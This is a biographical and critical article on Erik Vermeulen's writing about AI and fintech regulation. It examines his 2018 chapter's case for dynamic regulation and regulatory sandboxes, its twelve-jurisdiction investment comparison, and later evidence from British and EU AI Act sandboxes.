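Vermeulen called his new interests Governance Tomorrow. A TIAS biography from his years at Philips Lighting describes its goal as finding the kind of company organisation and regulation that "maximizes opportunities for business success" while technology keeps changing. The biography also mentions the creativity and fulfilment of everyone involved in a firm, but not the protection of outsiders. The 2017 article has much the same emphasis.

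By 2017 or 2018, Governance Tomorrow had also become a platform that, according to ECGI, Vermeulen had recently co-founded. It was meant to help governments, large companies and start-ups make better choices in a digital and decentralised world. ECGI's page lists no other founder and describes Vermeulen as a "global futurist".

### Essays and talks since 2019

Vermeulen applied the same ideas to AI in a 2018 chapter and continued to write for general readers on Medium. The Conference Board lists "content creator" as the third part of his work, after his university and company posts, and says he was a top writer on Medium in innovation, education and gaming. Tilburg University records several invited talks but does not give their titles or dates.

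Vermeulen wrote his essays of 2023 to 2025 after ChatGPT had made generative AI, which produces text and images on request, familiar to the public. In 2023 he published "AI isn't scary. People are", which appears on Tilburg University's staff page. According to its subtitle, "we have no choice" and must welcome artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In March 2024 he turned to his own profession in *The tyranny of rankings in an artificially intelligent world* (Vermeulen, 2024), which uses academic writing as its example.

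The later titles are gloomier. *An innocent conversation, a creeping takeover, and a dystopian future* (Vermeulen, 2024) appeared in December 2024. Its subtitle ends "But we have a choice", the opposite of what he had written the year before, but the title does not mention AI, so he may have had something else in mind. *The rise of artificial stupidity* (Vermeulen, 2025) followed in August 2025. He may have become more wary of the technology, but these titles are weak evidence that he changed his mind about how to regulate it, because he wrote them for a popular website, where gloomy headlines attract readers.

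## The 2018 chapter on AI regulation and its investment data

Vermeulen's main work on AI regulation is *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a chapter he wrote with Mark Fenwick and Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, a legal scholar who had mostly studied cloud computing and databases. They proposed that governments that want to attract AI companies adopt dynamic regulation, the approach Kaal had developed. They also proposed building innovation ecosystems, which are local networks of start-ups, large firms, investors, universities and public bodies whose contacts produce new businesses. To support the case for dynamic regulation, they compared investment in twelve jurisdictions.

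The chapter appeared in the Springer book *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law*, which Corrales Compagnucci and Fenwick edited with Nikolaus Forgó. A version went up on arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, in July 2024. The arXiv version's references include works from 2019, so somebody updated it after the book came out.

### Four types of AI

Fenwick and colleagues sorted AI into four types. Type 1 machines only react and do a single job, such as reviewing loan agreements or playing the board game Go, as Google's AlphaGo does. Type 2 machines, such as self-driving cars, chatbots and digital assistants, have just enough memory to act sensibly in a particular setting. Type 3 machines can understand the thoughts and emotions that affect how people behave. Type 4 machines, the kind seen in Hollywood films, are self-aware, superintelligent and presumably conscious.

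They wanted a broad definition because people who think only of Type 4 may conclude that there is nothing to do yet. In *How to Respond to Artificial Intelligence in FinTech* (2017), an article for a magazine published by the Japan Economic Foundation, Fenwick and Vermeulen had already complained that many finance professionals seemed to think of AI as science fiction that they could ignore for another ten years.

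The four types are rather loosely defined. The only example of Type 3 is Pepper, a robot sold by SoftBank, and the evidence that it understands emotions is that it can organise a lot of data to hold a "human-like" conversation. A chatbot, which the chapter classes as Type 2, does much the same. The chapter also doesn't use the types in its proposals, since it never matches a kind of rule to a kind of machine.

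The chapter put the "singularity", when AI surpasses human abilities, "some decades away", and the 2017 article with Kaal had described AI as not creative. The first statement now looks far too confident, and the second is out of date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended its AI Act, refers to the "widespread use" of AI systems that generate intimate images, video and audio of people without their consent. It also puts one EU office in charge of many systems built on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and do not clearly fit any of the four types.

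### Rules that stay open to change

Fenwick and colleagues rejected two simpler policies, strict control before products reach the market and deregulation. They argued that strict control may stifle innovation or drive talent and capital abroad, and that deregulation may let companies sell products that cause unforeseen harm.

Their case for something in between depends on a distinction between risk and uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past claims. With AI, they argued, any list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and some systems are already too complicated for anyone to understand. They therefore borrowed the idea of "measured action" from the French sociologist Michel Callon, in which officials consult experts and the public, then take a provisional step that they can change later.

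This makes sense if somebody notices the harm in time to reverse it. If a lender's software turns down good borrowers, for example, the regulator can order a correction and the borrowers can apply again. The chapter has no test for telling such harms from those that are hard to detect or undo.

The chapter's main practical tool is again the regulatory sandbox. Some banking experts had told Fenwick and Vermeulen that a sandbox only advertised a country's openness to technology, because regulators could usually exempt firms from rules anyway. Australia, for instance, had a fintech exemption.

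Fenwick and colleagues replied that sandboxes let regulators, companies and consumers learn about a technology together. They also thought sandboxes would open technology to "democratic supervision and control". The first answer is convincing, but the second is hard to reconcile with the British sandbox, where people outside the test have no say.

### Ecosystems built around large companies

The second proposal was partly a criticism of European policy. Governments had tried to reproduce Silicon Valley, mainly by getting more venture capital to start-ups. Public bodies had become the main investors in European start-ups after the financial crisis. The European Commission and the European Investment Fund were setting up a fund with 25% public money to attract private investors.

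Fenwick and colleagues doubted that a shortage of venture capital was still the main problem. They argued that a boom brings in investors who do not know the business, and that founders who distrust them may prefer to get by on grants and loans from family. In their view, Europe had neglected partnerships between start-ups and established companies. These seemed especially useful in AI, where the technology is complicated and nobody can be sure which uses will succeed.

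They recommended corporate accelerators, programmes in which a large company hosts start-ups and gives them access to its expertise, contacts and sales channels. The company's employees work beside the founders and pick up ideas they would not have had on their own. The company should preferably not buy shares at this stage, because neither side knows what the start-up is worth, and if a corporate shareholder later declines to invest more, other investors may take that as a bad sign. Microsoft's accelerator took no shares and did not require start-ups to fit Microsoft's products, according to an interview with the accelerator's own head of communications.

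This advice differs from the corporate venture capital Vermeulen knew from Philips, in which the company becomes an investor. It also removes only some of the founders' worries, because a host can copy an idea without owning shares.

The chapter's charts show how many accelerators companies launched and on what terms. They do not compare start-ups that joined an accelerator with similar ones that did not, so it is unclear how much the programmes helped. The chapter also cites the investor Brad Feld, who argued that entrepreneurs have to lead a start-up community. An ecosystem built around established corporations would seem to be led by someone other than entrepreneurs, but the chapter does not discuss this conflict.

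The chapter proposes a central role for large companies, and Vermeulen worked for one. It also names Philips as a participant in COSTA, a Dutch scheme to bring large companies and start-ups together. The 2017 article with Kaal disclosed his company post, but the online version of the chapter lists no employer for any of its authors, and the Japan Economic Foundation article mentions only his chair at Tilburg. His job probably taught him a good deal about such partnerships, but it was also a reason to repeat the disclosure.

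In *Banking and Regulatory Responses to FinTech Revisited*, Fenwick and Vermeulen (2020) later applied the idea to banks. They proposed seven strategies for working with start-ups and wanted regulators to become "active participants" in the resulting ecosystems. A regulator in that position would learn about new products early but might find it harder to stop one it had helped develop.

### The twelve-jurisdiction comparison

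The chapter's evidence for dynamic regulation comes from fintech. Many fintech products, such as software that estimates whether a borrower will repay, already used AI in the chapter's broad sense. The twelve jurisdictions were Britain, China, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands, Russia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. Fenwick and colleagues divided regulators into reactive and proactive groups, each with several categories.

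| Group | Category | What regulators do | Example in the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | No action | Nothing specific to fintech | None |
| Reactive | Fragmented | Exempt some firms from some rules, without an overall plan | US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Proactive | Attention | Publish consultation papers or hold conferences | None |
| Proactive | Guidance | Advise firms on how to deal with the rules | A US plan for a national fintech charter |
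| Proactive | Experimentation | Run a sandbox | Britain |

They then used PitchBook figures to calculate the annual percentage change, from 2014 to 2016, in the number of fintech companies receiving their first venture capital investment. The number grew in six of the twelve jurisdictions in 2016. They saw some evidence of a slowdown where regulators were reactive, and some evidence that guidance and sandboxes made a place more attractive to new companies. They called these findings preliminary.

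The Japan Economic Foundation article had made what appears to be the same comparison a year earlier, in much stronger terms. It called the slowdown "clear" and said the evidence seemed to "prove the advantages" of sandboxes over other approaches. The chapter's wording is closer to what the data can support.

Neither version reports a significance test or any controls for other influences on investment, such as the state of the economy. The earlier article notes that Israel also attracted investors for other reasons, including its strong research and existing venture capital industry.

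Twelve cases are also so few that chance alone could produce a large difference. Suppose that investment grew in five of seven proactive jurisdictions but in only one of five reactive ones. If regulation had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about one time in eight.

Percentage growth also makes small markets look erratic. A country that went from two newly funded companies to five would show 150% growth, while one that went from 100 to 200 would show 100%.

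The way the chapter sorts countries into reactive and proactive regulators is another weakness. It uses American agencies as examples of both, and its text does not explain how to classify the United States as a whole. With so few cases, moving the United States from one group to the other could change the result.

For sandboxes in particular, the dates are a serious problem, because the data cover two years in which no sandbox was running and at most some months in which one was. Britain's FCA announced the introduction of its sandbox in April 2016, and other countries followed. Officials may also have taken an interest in fintech because it was already growing, in which case investment influenced regulation rather than the reverse.

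Even a much better study of this kind would measure investment, not safety. A country that attracted start-ups by scrapping its consumer protection rules would do well in this comparison, even though Fenwick and colleagues opposed that policy. The measure also doesn't fit their second proposal very well, because growth in venture capital is a doubtful sign of success if venture capital is no longer what start-ups mostly lack. According to a figure in the chapter, only 46% of recently acquired AI companies had ever received venture capital.

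The chapter uses investment data to judge whether regulation has worked, whereas the 2017 article with Kaal used it as a guide to what to regulate and when. A regulator who used the data for both purposes would have trouble interpreting a rise in investment, because it might mean that a technology needed attention or that the existing rules were working.

### Later evidence from Britain

Much better evidence now exists on whether sandboxes help firms raise money. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, studied British fintech firms instead of whole countries. Because firms entered the FCA's sandbox at different times, they could follow each firm's funding before and after it entered. The earlier working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), covers 2014 to 2019 and describes a large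 control group of comparable firms that stayed outside the sandbox. PitchBook is again a source, according to VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*.

After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital. Their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%, so a 10% chance would have become roughly 15%. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more.

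The detailed results are relevant to the dispute over whether a sandbox is only an advertisement. Small and young firms gained the most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors, who would normally know least about a firm. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that the sandbox gave investors useful information about a firm and founders useful advice about the rules. Fenwick and colleagues had urged regulators to give up their "fixation on finality and legal certainty", but firms seem to have benefited partly because the sandbox made the law more certain for them.

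This is good evidence that a sandbox helps the firms inside it, but weaker evidence for the chapter's claim about countries, because some investors may have moved their money from other British firms. The rise in foreign investors makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect. The FCA may also have admitted firms that would have done well anyway, although the comparison with similar firms reduces this risk. The main results concern funding, survival and patents, so they don't show whether customers were any safer.

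### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The European Union has since extended regulatory sandboxes from fintech to AI in general. Its 2024 AI Act requires every member state to set up or join one. More than 50 countries had adopted fintech sandboxes by 2020, so the EU requirement does not show that the chapter had much influence.

Most governments were slow to set up sandboxes. A year before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, only Spain had one running and 16 member states had not announced any plans, according to Deirdre Ahern's figures, cited by Marcelin (2026) in *AI regulatory sandboxes*. In April 2026 the European Commission's detailed rules for the sandboxes were still a draft. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) identified three difficulties for member states: building enough capacity, coordinating with one another and making the sandboxes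 attractive to companies.

The EU then gave member states another year, until 2 August 2027, to get their national sandboxes running. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

Even the new timetable is tight. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have four months to use it before then, while the FCA's standard test in Britain took three to six months.

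The EU's sandboxes also differ from the one Fenwick and colleagues described, a "deregulated space" where some of the usual rules did not apply. Under the AI Act, a company mainly uses the sandbox to find out how to comply. If it follows the agreed plan in good faith, it is exempt from administrative fines but still liable for any harm it causes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objected that companies get little in return for volunteering for such close scrutiny.

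The British results suggest that advice from a regulator can be quite valuable, at least to founders who do not know the rules. But British fintech firms also got help towards the authorisation they needed to do business, so an AI company may gain less from the EU's version.

Marcelin warns that AI companies may choose the country with the least strict sandbox. Vermeulen had long favoured competition between legislatures, and a country that attracted companies this way could have done well in the chapter's comparison. For the EU, such choices would be a failure of enforcement, since the AI Act is supposed to apply equally in every member state.

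Spain has come closest to the kind of learning Fenwick and colleagues hoped for. Its sandbox opened in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk AI systems. That December, the Spanish authority used what it had learned to publish guidelines on complying with the Act.
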